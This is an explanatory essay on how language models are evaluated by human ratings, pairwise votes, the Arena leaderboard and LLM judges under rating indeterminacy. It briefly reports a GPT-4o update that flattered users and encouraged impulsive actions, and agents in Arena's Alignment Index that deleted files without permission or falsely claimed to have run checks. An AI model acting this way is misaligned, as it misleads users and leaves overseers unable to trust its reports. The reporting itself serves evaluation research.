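In practice, rounding is less dangerous than in the example. Over hundreds of outputs of widely varying quality, it adds about the same amount to both models' averages. Disagreement between raters also helps. Suppose raters' utilities for each output are spread evenly from half a point below the value in the table to half a point above it. Some raters will then give X's outputs a 4 and others a 5, for an average of 4.4. Y's two outputs will average 3.6 and 4.6, or 4.1 together, so X is ahead by the correct 0.3. Rounding is therefore most dangerous when there are few outputs of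 similar quality and the raters agree closely.

### Different end points

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, such as 0 to 100, to avoid rounding. But one rater might score everything between 0 and 10 while another scores everything between 90 and 100. If both rate every model equally often, their difference in strictness cancels out, as it did for the translators in Freitag and colleagues' study.

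Averaging doesn't cancel out differences in how much of the scale raters use. Suppose two raters put model Y ahead by 5 points and a third puts model X ahead by 40. X wins by an average of 10 points, although most of the raters prefer Y. The third rater may care more about the difference or may simply spread scores more widely, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

The computer scientist Craig Boutilier proved that averaging across raters works if they all agree on the best and worst possible outcomes and give these the same two scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think translation studies can meet these conditions, because researchers can show every rater a correct and an incorrect version. Researchers can't do the same for stories, which have no single best version.

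In Belz and Kow's *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (2010), eight students used a slider without numbers to rate computer-generated descriptions of furniture and faces. The scores depended more on the rater than on the system, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's worry is realistic. But the raters agreed much better on the order of the systems. Their agreement on fluency was 0.68 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), slightly above the 0.65 of a second group that compared the descriptions in pairs.

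Belz and Kow ran similar experiments on weather forecasts and on references to people in Wikipedia articles. In all three experiments, people agreed more on clarity when they compared texts than when they rated them (0.57 against 0.47, 0.63 against 0.50 and 0.72 against 0.54). Agreement on fluency was about the same with either method. The students who compared texts also used a slider, fairly consistently, to show how strongly they preferred one.

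Another approach is to give raters a common reference point. In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) showed crowd workers a reference text with a fixed score and asked them to score other texts in proportion, so a text twice as good got twice the score. Workers also saw the competing texts together and ranked them. Compared with a six-point scale, agreement between workers rose from 0.12 to 0.42 on naturalness and from 0.41 to 0.68 on overall quality. Of the three methods tested, only this one clearly separated all three systems on overall quality. A single reference fixes only one point on each rater's scale, so two raters can still space their other scores differently.

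### Rare disasters

Independence fails when one kind of output, such as offensive text in Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's example, can make a model unusable. Suppose a company prefers chatbot X to chatbot Y, and both then acquire the same small chance of abusing customers. Under the axiom, the company should still prefer X. But if that risk prevents it from releasing either chatbot, it may no longer care which is better.

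A short rating scale makes this worse by limiting how much one disastrous reply can lower the average. If a model gets a 5 for each of 99 replies and a 1 for a single dangerous one, it averages 4.96 and ranks above a harmless model that averages 4.9.

Comparisons have a similar fault because they record which output won but not by how much. Suppose X's output is better than Y's by 1 point of utility on nine prompts out of ten and worse by 50 points on the tenth. X wins 90% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a lead of log 9, or about 2.2. Yet X's total utility over the ten prompts is 41 points lower than Y's.

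Ratings from 1 to 5 wouldn't reveal this either. X could lose the tenth prompt by at most 4 points, so it could still score half a point higher on average. Researchers need a scale long enough to express the loss and raters willing to use all of it. MQM, the error-marking method for translations, partly meets this need by giving a garbled segment a penalty of 25 points and a minor error a penalty of only 1.

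Whether Y is the better model depends on what it is used for. Someone who wants ideas for a poem would be better off with X, because they can ignore one terrible suggestion in ten, but a patient who wants advice about medicines would be better off with Y. Neither an average nor a win rate can determine which model is better for a given use, because each fixes in advance how much a terrible answer counts.

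### Asking about the whole model

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking raters to compare the models directly. Each rater reads several outputs from two models and estimates the chance that one model is better than the other. The researchers average these estimates and test whether the result differs from 50%. Raters can base their estimates on the average output, the worst one or anything else that matters to them.

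To test the method, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recruited 100 crowd workers and kept 90. Each worker read stories written for five prompts by a person and by four versions of GPT-3 (Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, from smallest to largest). Workers estimated five probabilities and rated one story by each writer on a scale of 1 to 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected each larger model to beat the next smaller one, people to beat Ada, and people and Davinci to tie.

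| Comparison | Expected result | Average estimated chance that the first is better | First writer's lead in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage and Ada | Babbage better | 69% (p < 0.01) | 0.64 (p < 0.01) |
| Curie and Babbage | Curie better | 63% (p < 0.01) | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci and Curie | Davinci better | 57.5% (p < 0.01) | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Ada and human | Human better | 42% (p < 0.10) | −0.82 (p < 0.01) |
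| Human and Davinci | No difference | 54% (not significant) | −0.39 (p < 0.10) |

At a significance threshold of p < 0.10, the new method recovered all five expected preferences and ratings recovered only two. At the more usual threshold of 0.05, the new method recovered four, because it missed the human lead over Ada, and ratings recovered three, because they no longer wrongly found a difference between people and Davinci. Ratings also put the four GPT-3 models in the expected order, although two of the gaps weren't significant.

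The comparison also favoured the new method, because workers based each estimate on five stories per writer but rated only the first. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reply that the ratings provided enough data, since they calculate that every test was almost certain to detect a difference of the size they observed. That claim is hard to reconcile with the results, because such a test would have found the leads of Curie and Davinci significant.

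The expected preferences are assumptions. Larger GPT-3 models wrote more coherent text, so it's reasonable to expect most readers to prefer their stories, but size doesn't guarantee a more enjoyable story. The expected tie between people and Davinci has less support. It's based on Clark and colleagues' finding that crowd workers couldn't tell GPT-3's writing from a person's, but readers can prefer one of two stories without knowing who wrote either. The researchers had also shortened the human stories to the length of the longest machine-written one for the same prompt. Some probably lost their endings, so they may have deserved their lower ratings.

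In a second experiment, it was easier to predict which images should be better. The image generator DALL-E made pictures from normal prompts and from the same prompts with the words shuffled, so that "ball on a chair" might become "chair on a ball". Raters correctly judged the pictures from normal prompts to be better, whether they saw one, two, four or eight from each source. But the researchers kept only 29 of 60 recruits, mainly because they excluded people whose estimates for "A is better" and "B is better" added up to more than 110%. The experiment also didn't include ordinary ratings, so it can't show that the new method works better than they do.

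Raters were also surprisingly confident after seeing only one picture from each source. Their percentages therefore partly reflect how confident they tend to be, which brings back the problem of different scales. If one rater says 100% and two say 40%, the average is 60%, which contradicts the majority. The method also doesn't measure how much better a model is, so a company can't use it to decide whether an improvement is worth paying for.

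### When ratings and rankings disagree

If ratings and comparisons both reflect the same utilities, they should favour the same outputs. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of replies from a small chatbot, Alpaca-7B. Thirteen crowd workers rated replies one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the replies in pairs, choosing the better one or calling them equal. The researchers merged three workers' answers per item in each format and found that the two formats disagreed on about 60% of pairs.

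Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format. In 45% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, while in 14% ratings favoured one reply and rankings the other. Still, the formats agreed on only 41% of pairs, not much more than the 33% expected by chance given how often each produced ties and wins.

Much of the mismatch between ratings and rankings may be ordinary disagreement between people, since different workers used each format. Bansal and colleagues found that one worker's ranking matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Ratings and rankings agreed 63% of the time by the same scoring, so switching formats made about as much difference as switching people. The comparison is rough because each format pooled three workers, which should make its results steadier than one worker's ranking.

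The format itself does seem to have some effect. When the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo judged 42,000 pairs in both formats, its two judgments differed for 58% of them, although only 9% were reversals. People's explanations suggest one reason, which is that they may look at different qualities in each format. For one pair, the workers who ranked the replies liked the second for being dense and found the first dull, while those who rated them separately marked the dense reply down for not following the instructions.

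Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the feedback format could change which model wins. They trained one scorer on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. Each scorer picked the best of 64 Alpaca replies to each of 553 new prompts, and crowd workers judged the picks against replies from an OpenAI model.

| How people judged the replies | Gain in win rate, scorer trained on ratings | Gain in win rate, scorer trained on rankings |
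|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are relative to picking an Alpaca reply at random. Each format favoured the scorer trained on the same format, but with 553 prompts, the 0.7-point difference under ratings is well within chance. It is safer to conclude that only the rankings showed a clear winner. A researcher who used only one format would still have reached a conclusion that depended on which one they chose.

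Several newer methods combine ratings and comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary output, so that one formula can use both. It describes a simple setting in which splitting a fixed budget between ratings and comparisons gives more accurate scores than spending it all on either. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, while comparisons are better at ordering the top contenders once these have been identified.

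Comparisons can take most of the judging time because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of items. Ten items make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 experts spent about 7 hours rating paintings and 108 comparing them.

### Differences of taste

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* gives each item a single utility, just as Bradley–Terry gives each model a single strength. A single score only works if raters broadly agree on what is good.

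Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, gives an example from GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with emotions. One comment was "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five raters tagged it as follows:

- excitement and joy
- approval and relief
- admiration
- gratitude
- approval and desire

The dataset's creators kept any label that at least two raters had chosen, so approval was the only "true" emotion, even though three of the five raters hadn't chosen it. Some of this disagreement comes from the set of labels the raters were given. Every rater picked at least one pleasant emotion, so they would probably have been unanimous if the only options had been "positive" and "negative".

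Kucharski also compared each rater's labels with the final labels across the dataset and found that most raters matched them poorly. A language model trained on the final labels matched them better than 87% of the raters did. The model had mainly learned what the creators' merging rule tended to produce, so this result doesn't show superhuman skill at reading emotions.

Comparisons sometimes can't be combined into scores that match the majority's preferences. Suppose three readers rank models A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each reader is consistent, but the group has no favourite. The Bradley–Terry model would give A, B and C the same score and predict that each has a 50% chance of winning any comparison, although readers split two to one on every pair.

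When raters disagree, the best way to tell taste from carelessness is to check whether each rater is self-consistent. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven raters compared stories on several qualities and overall. They were unanimous on some pairs where one story was clearly better and split on others, largely because they weighted the qualities differently. For six of the seven, the overall choice matched their choice on one particular quality well above chance, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.83. Careless clicking wouldn't produce that consistency, though seven people are too few to show how common each pattern is.

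Professionals can disagree in the same way. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes experts' disagreements over mental-health replies to different clinical philosophies and argues that averaging can't resolve those disagreements. Suppose one clinician gives a reply 5 for listening patiently and another gives it 1 for not sending the user to a crisis line at once. The average is 3, a mediocre score, though neither clinician thinks the reply is mediocre.

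Carelessness still affects ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much raters' answers varied on related items, compared with random answering. Most raters were more consistent than random answering would be, but their consistency ranged continuously, with no separate group of bad raters. Researchers therefore can't isolate taste by removing a few people.

Seeing the full spread of opinion on an item takes many more raters than the usual three. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 answers per item from a total of 2,296 people. People rated 750 replies to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, from 1 to 5, and compared 500 pairs of replies. They often disagreed widely, and for some pairs, nearly equal numbers chose each of the five options from "much better" to "much worse".

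Jiang and colleagues then tested how well automatic scorers tracked the average rating. Over all 750 replies, the average correlation was 0.33 for learned scorers and 0.31 for language-model judges. On the 30 replies with the widest spread of ratings, these fell to −0.07 and 0.07. But when they picked the 30 replies by the share of raters outside the largest group, the learned scorers' correlation rose to 0.38. They conclude that automatic scorers do worse where people disagree, however disagreement is measured, but the result for learned scorers on this second measure contradicts that.

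Some of the drop may also be a statistical effect. Replies that divide people tend to have averages near the middle of the scale, which leaves less variation for a scorer to predict, and those averages are less precise. If half of readers would give a reply 1 and half 5, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.4, compared with 0.1 if ratings typically fall about half a point from their average.

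Kucharski suggests handling subjective labels in one of three ways: trying to reproduce one particular expert's judgment, openly making the merged answer the target, or predicting the whole spread of answers. The last keeps the most information, because it shows whether raters agreed on a reply with an average of 3 or split between high and low ratings. But it also needs far more data. Jiang and colleagues collected 18,750 ratings for their 750 replies, whereas three raters per reply would have required 2,250.

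## Are public voting leaderboards better ground truth?

Public votes avoid some of the problems with paid ratings. Voters judge answers to their own questions, and there are enough votes to separate models that a few hundred ratings would leave tied. But a vote still records which answer someone liked at the time, and many voters don't check the facts. The best-known voting site has begun to publish separate measures of accuracy and of how models behave during long tasks.

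### How Arena turns votes into ranks

The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, and two models answer it side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote.

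*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site's founders turned these votes into a leaderboard. They fit Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and put a confidence interval around each score. The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, so they weight each vote by one divided by the probability of showing its pair. Without these weights, the most frequently shown pairs would dominate the scores.

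Arena reports the scores on a scale like the one used in chess, where a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning a vote. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Suppose A scores 1,310 and B scores 1,300, each give or take 10 points, and C scores 1,280, give or take 5. The intervals of A and B overlap, so both rank first. C ranks third because its interval ends at 1,285, while those of A and B start at 1,300 and 1,290.

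These intervals cover only the luck of which votes came in. They would be just as narrow if every voter shared the same bias.

### The founders' check against experts

By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, or roughly 8,000 votes per model. Visitors wrote new prompts every day, so developers couldn't train a model on the test questions in advance, as they can with a fixed test. The prompts were also varied. Chiang and colleagues grouped them by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest holding only 1% of the prompts.

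Most votes concern a prompt that nobody else judged, so researchers can't measure agreement between voters directly. Chiang and colleagues instead had Berkeley graduate students, whom they called experts, rejudge a random sample of 160 contests. The students didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each contest. Every contest in the sample matched GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, against either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo.

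Voters agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality and attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

But raw agreement is misleading here, because GPT-4-Turbo won so many of the contests that judges would often agree by chance. The published win rates allow a rough correction, if every judgment counts as a choice of one model or the other:

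| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Judges compared | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
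| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

The sample is small, so each kappa is imprecise, but the check gives little reason to trust a single vote. It gives better support to the ranking, since voters and experts both put GPT-4-Turbo far ahead of its opponents. These contests were lopsided, so they don't show whether votes can correctly order two models of nearly equal quality, which is harder.

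Careless votes can shrink a model's lead without changing its rank. If a fifth of voters choose at random, a model that should win 90% of its contests will win 82%. This may partly explain why GPT-4-Turbo's win rates were 6 to 13 points lower with voters than with experts.

### Who votes, and on what

Researchers can describe and screen a pool of paid raters, but Arena's voters select themselves. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. In their data, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. The average conversation had only 1.3 turns, so voters mostly judged a first answer and didn't see how well the model handled longer tasks.

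The mix of prompts affects the scores too. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on recommending films. The gap between these two models would therefore be much larger on a leaderboard with mostly programming prompts than on one about films. GPT-4-Turbo may have favoured GPT-4, its close relative, but that wouldn't easily explain such a large difference between topics.

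A company that wants a model to review contracts learns little from Arena's overall score. Arena now publishes rankings for different kinds of task, and in December 2025 it compared models on "expert" prompts separately from general ones.

Votes can also be manipulated. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with the site's developers to add defences.

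### Length and formatting

Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold text. In August 2024, the site introduced style control, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula with terms for the differences between two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The fit then estimates how much each difference affects votes and removes that effect from the models' scores.

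Suppose two models write equally good answers, but one writes longer answers and wins 60% of the votes only because of their length. The ordinary formula gives that model a lead of 0.4, or about 70 points on Arena's scale. With a term for length, the fit can attribute the 0.4 to length and score the two models equally.

When the developers first applied style control, length had by far the largest effect of the features they measured. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

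Style control can correct too much or too little. When a longer answer wins because it contains more useful information, the adjustment may take away credit that the model deserves. It also leaves in the effects of any style the formula doesn't measure, such as flattery or a confident tone. Tone matters because crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment noticed the fewest errors in the most assertive replies. Arena defends rewarding style to some extent, because clear writing and formatting help the reader, but says the greater worry is that style can hide errors.

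The annotation company Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, including a vote for an answer that invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI judged the votes itself, and it has an interest in the result because it sells human annotation. The 52% figure is also unlikely to hold for votes in general, because votes no better than coin flips couldn't have put GPT-4-Turbo so far ahead of weaker models. Such low agreement is more plausible in close contests, where both answers have merits.

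### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a score of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard. That score came from an "experimental" version that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the version people could download. The experimental version wrote long, cheerful answers full of emojis. Surge AI gives the example of a user who asks what time it is and gets bullet points and bold text without a straight answer.

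The site said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. It published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers, changed its rules for developers, and added the downloadable version of Maverick to the leaderboard, where it ranked about 32nd.

The two versions may have differed in more than style, so we can't attribute the whole drop to formatting. The voters may also have been right about their own preferences. The score was misleading because readers took it as evidence about a different model and treated a preference for chatty answers as evidence of general ability.

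### Private testing and unequal data

Meta had also tested many versions on the site before the release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta variants in a single month. They studied 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers and found that a few large companies could test many variants at once and keep the disappointing scores secret. The team had a stake in the findings, since many of its members worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

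Testing many variants can raise a score by luck alone. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants, and the standard error of each score is 10 points. On average, the best of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high. That adds only about 3 percentage points to the expected win rate against an equal opponent, but it could be enough to change the order near the top of the leaderboard.

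The site replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, and that Singh and colleagues' simulation of the effect was flawed. The first point partly answers the criticism, because a released model keeps collecting votes, which gradually correct a score that started high by luck. But if the variants differ, the company can release the one whose habits please voters most, and its high score will last as votes accumulate, even if the model is no better at anything else.

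Singh and colleagues also found that a few companies got most of the data. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. To test whether the data helps, they increased Arena data from zero to 70% of a model's training mix. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so this experiment doesn't directly show a gain in human votes.

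In October 2026, Arena announced that it had trained image models on 5 million of its own votes together with explicit quality criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live leaderboard for generated images. The training may well have improved the images, but a high score is weaker evidence of quality when the model was trained on the same kind of votes that determine the score.

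Singh and colleagues also found that the site had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. This is a problem because the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a model's strength is fixed and that scores from different contests are comparable. If visitors start asking harder questions after a model has left, its old score no longer shows how it would do against newer models.

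Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on private tests, for instance three at a time. They also wanted it to sample models fairly, retire open and closed models at equal rates and list every removal. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* said the site planned improvements. The site released the code that computes its rankings in December 2025 and the full history of its leaderboards in April 2026. Outsiders can use these to check how the published rankings were produced, but the history leaves out private scores that the site never published.

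### Approval without quality

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with feedback from its own users. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

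Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that one of the update's changes added a training reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also says it focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

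Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers felt the model was slightly "off". OpenAI released it anyway, partly because of good results in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of everyone else. These tests did measure users' approval, but OpenAI was wrong to rely on it.

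This is OpenAI's own account of its mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes. It also concerns training on clicks, whereas Arena's voters compare two anonymous answers. But in both cases, users judge the advice before they see its consequences. Someone told that quitting their job is a brilliant idea can approve of the answer that day and regret following it a month later.

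### Adding facts to votes

In July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, because checking claims by hand is slow and voters may miss errors. Its software splits answers into separate claims and keeps those that a web search can settle. AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the "factuality contest", and a larger margin counts as a stronger win.

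If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties on factuality when those claims are true overall and loses when they are false. A model therefore can't lose on factuality by declining to answer, although it will probably lose votes.

Arena fits one set of scores to both kinds of contest by minimising

(1 − w) × error on votes + w × error on factuality

By default, w is 25%. The adjusted ranking is optional, and visitors see the ordinary one unless they change a setting.

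The audit covered about 130,000 text contests. Answers contained an average of five checkable claims, and the software judged 87% of claims true, leaving about two judged false for every three answers. Models that voters liked were only slightly more factual on average, and Arena calls votes and factuality "largely orthogonal", meaning nearly unrelated. Most of the top models by votes lost points as the weight on factuality increased. OpenAI's models mostly rose or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell heavily.

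This is strong evidence that votes are a poor guide to accuracy, though it depends on an automatic fact-checker. Arena calibrated the checker's probabilities against a set of verified annotations, but some errors must remain. Also, because the score is an average, an answer with one false claim out of ten scores about 90%, while an answer with one false claim out of two scores about 50%. A model could therefore improve its score by adding easy true claims to an answer that contains a dangerous mistake.

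### Agents and the company in late 2026

Voting on two answers works badly when a model spends an hour building a website. In Arena's Agent Mode, launched in June 2026, the visitor works with one randomly chosen model that can search the web, run commands and edit files. Arena scores each model against the average model on four signals and gives them equal weight:

- Task completion: how often users confirm that a task is done.
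- Praise versus complaint: whether users write more positive or negative comments during a task.
- Steerability: whether the model's next response fixes a problem that the user has pointed out.
- Bash reliability: how quickly the model recovers after its own mistake makes a command fail.

Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) had drawn on 1,064,228 sessions with 69 models by November 22. Claude Fable 5.2 led the overall index by 107 points but trailed Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 8 points on task completion. Its overall lead therefore came mainly from the other signals, and a user who cares only about finished tasks might choose another model.

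The new signals come closer to measuring useful work than a vote on one reply does, but the first three still depend on what users notice. "Task completion" records a user's confirmation, which a user can give even when the model didn't finish the task. Arena's separate Alignment Index partly covers this gap by counting how often a model falsely claims to have completed a task, acts without permission, or attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts. When Arena introduced the index in October 2026, it had compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions and found that even the best sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run.

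By then, Arena had become a large business. The company claims tens of millions of visitors a month (IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). Since September 2025, it has sold detailed performance analyses based on its users' feedback to businesses and AI model developers. Constantin put the annualised revenue from this service at $100 million in June (*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

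Arena therefore earns money from companies whose products it ranks. This gives it a reason to please them, but also to protect its reputation for neutrality, because its rankings would be worth little without it. None of the criticisms above shows that a payment changed a ranking. Still, the conflict of interest makes Singh and colleagues' request for the private scores more pressing, since a developer can pay for detailed feedback on what voters like while the public sees only the final leaderboard.

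## What is lost when several answers fit and raters must pick one?

Paid rating tasks and public votes usually record one answer per person, even when that person thinks another is just as good. For example, a rater might have to label the comment "Nice work, genius" as toxic or not toxic without seeing the conversation around it. The comment could be an insult or friendly teasing, so the rater could defend either label, but the form accepts only one and the researcher never learns about the other. This matters most when researchers use such labels to choose a language-model judge, because a judge may settle these cases differently from people.

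### Indeterminacy, disagreement and carelessness

In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) distinguish two reasons several answers can fit. A task is ambiguous if it gives raters too little information to settle on one reading, as with the comment above. It is vague if it doesn't set a clear threshold, such as how rude a comment must be to count as toxic. More context can fix ambiguity, but vagueness needs a more exact definition. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call the result rating indeterminacy, meaning that a single rater may find more than one answer reasonable.

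Disagreement between raters is a different matter. One person may be sure that a comment is toxic and another equally sure that it isn't, perhaps because their tastes differ. Carelessness is different again, because a careless rater would give a different answer after reading properly, whereas a rater facing an indeterminate item would still find both answers reasonable. All three can produce the same split in the labels. (Raters can also find that no option fits, which is the opposite problem.)

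### Why forced choices hide the difference

Guerdan and colleagues' model starts from the response set, which contains every answer a rater would accept. With two labels there are three possible sets. A second part of the model gives the chance that a rater with each set picks each label when forced to choose:

| Labels the rater accepts | Chance of picking "toxic" | Chance of picking "not toxic" |
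|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" | 100% | 0% |
| Only "not toxic" | 0% | 100% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

The last row describes raters who flip a coin. Real raters may lean one way, for example by choosing "toxic" whenever they are in doubt.

Suppose two groups of raters each label a different comment. In group A, half the raters accept only "toxic" and half accept only "not toxic". In group B, every rater accepts both labels and flips a coin to choose one. Both groups report about 50% toxic, but "toxic" is acceptable to half of group A and to all of group B. Hiring more raters wouldn't reveal this difference, because both results would only get closer to 50%.

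A little algebra shows why. Let a be the share of raters who accept only "toxic", b the share who accept both labels, and p the chance that someone in the second group picks "toxic". Then

share reporting "toxic" = a + p × b

Even if the researcher knows that p is 0.5, the reported share gives only one equation for two unknowns, a and b. A share of 50% fits group A (a = 0.5, b = 0), group B (a = 0, b = 1) and many mixtures, such as a = 0.25 and b = 0.5.

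The general version is O = Fθ, where O lists the share of raters picking each label, F holds the chances in the table, and θ lists the share of raters with each response set. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if nobody is careless, θ can be recovered from O only when the task is "fully specified", meaning the instructions leave each rater with exactly one correct option. Otherwise there are more response sets than labels, and the equation has no unique solution. To allow for carelessness, they add a matrix E that converts the shares for the sets raters would accept on careful reading into the shares for the sets they actually have in mind, so that O = F(Eθ).

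The lost information can change decisions. A website might hide any comment that at least 70% of raters would accept labeling "toxic". It should then hide group B's comment and keep group A's, but the forced choices put both at 50%, so it keeps both. Response sets don't determine what the policy should be. Everyone in group B would also accept "not toxic", so a site that worries more about censorship could reasonably keep that comment. But the site can make this choice only if it knows that the two comments differ.

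### How forced choices can favour the wrong judge

To collect response sets from a language-model judge, researchers ask it to select every label that could reasonably apply, and run it several times on the same item. Guerdan and colleagues give a numerical example with two judges, shown here as if the task were to label one comment:

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | Label picked when both fit | Forced choices for "toxic" |
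|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | "Not toxic" | 40% |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | "Toxic" | 40% |
| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | "Toxic" | 50% |

Judge Z looks perfect when researchers compare forced choices, because it matches people's 40% exactly, even though "not toxic" is among its acceptable labels in every run and only 60% of people accept that label. Judge W has the same response sets as people and differs only in which label it picks when both fit.

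Guerdan and colleagues instead recommend comparing how often people and the judge accept each label, then adding up the squared differences. People accept "toxic" 50% and "not toxic" 60% of the time. Judge Z accepts them 40% and 100% of the time, so its error is 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17. Judge W's error is zero.

In simulations with 50 artificial judges, the choice of measure made little difference when the task was fully specified, or when people and judges leaned the same way in doubtful cases. But when they leaned in opposite directions, measures based on majority labels selected poor judges.

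### Tests on real rating tasks

Guerdan and colleagues then tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 existing rating tasks. The tasks included labelling comments as toxic, judging whether summaries were fluent or relevant, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, are now old, but people still have to choose between newer judges in the same way.

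Guerdan and colleagues prompted each judge model for its response sets, but they had to simulate people's response sets because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed that a fixed share of the people who had picked the negative label, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. If 40% of raters picked "toxic" and this share is 30%, then 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 58% would accept "toxic". The researchers didn't know the share, so they tried a range of values taken from the judges. The judges' values for the fluency of summaries ran from 10% to 53%.

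Guerdan and colleagues picked the judge that scored best on each measure of agreement, then tested how well it decided which outputs to filter out and how well it estimated how common a property is. Judges picked by standard validation with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those picked by comparing response sets.

On fluency, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent, but one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first. Choosing the judge by that ranking would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimate. This happened even with the hidden share for people set to zero, so the mismatch came entirely from the judges' own response sets. On one of the sentence tasks, however, forced choices led to the right judge.

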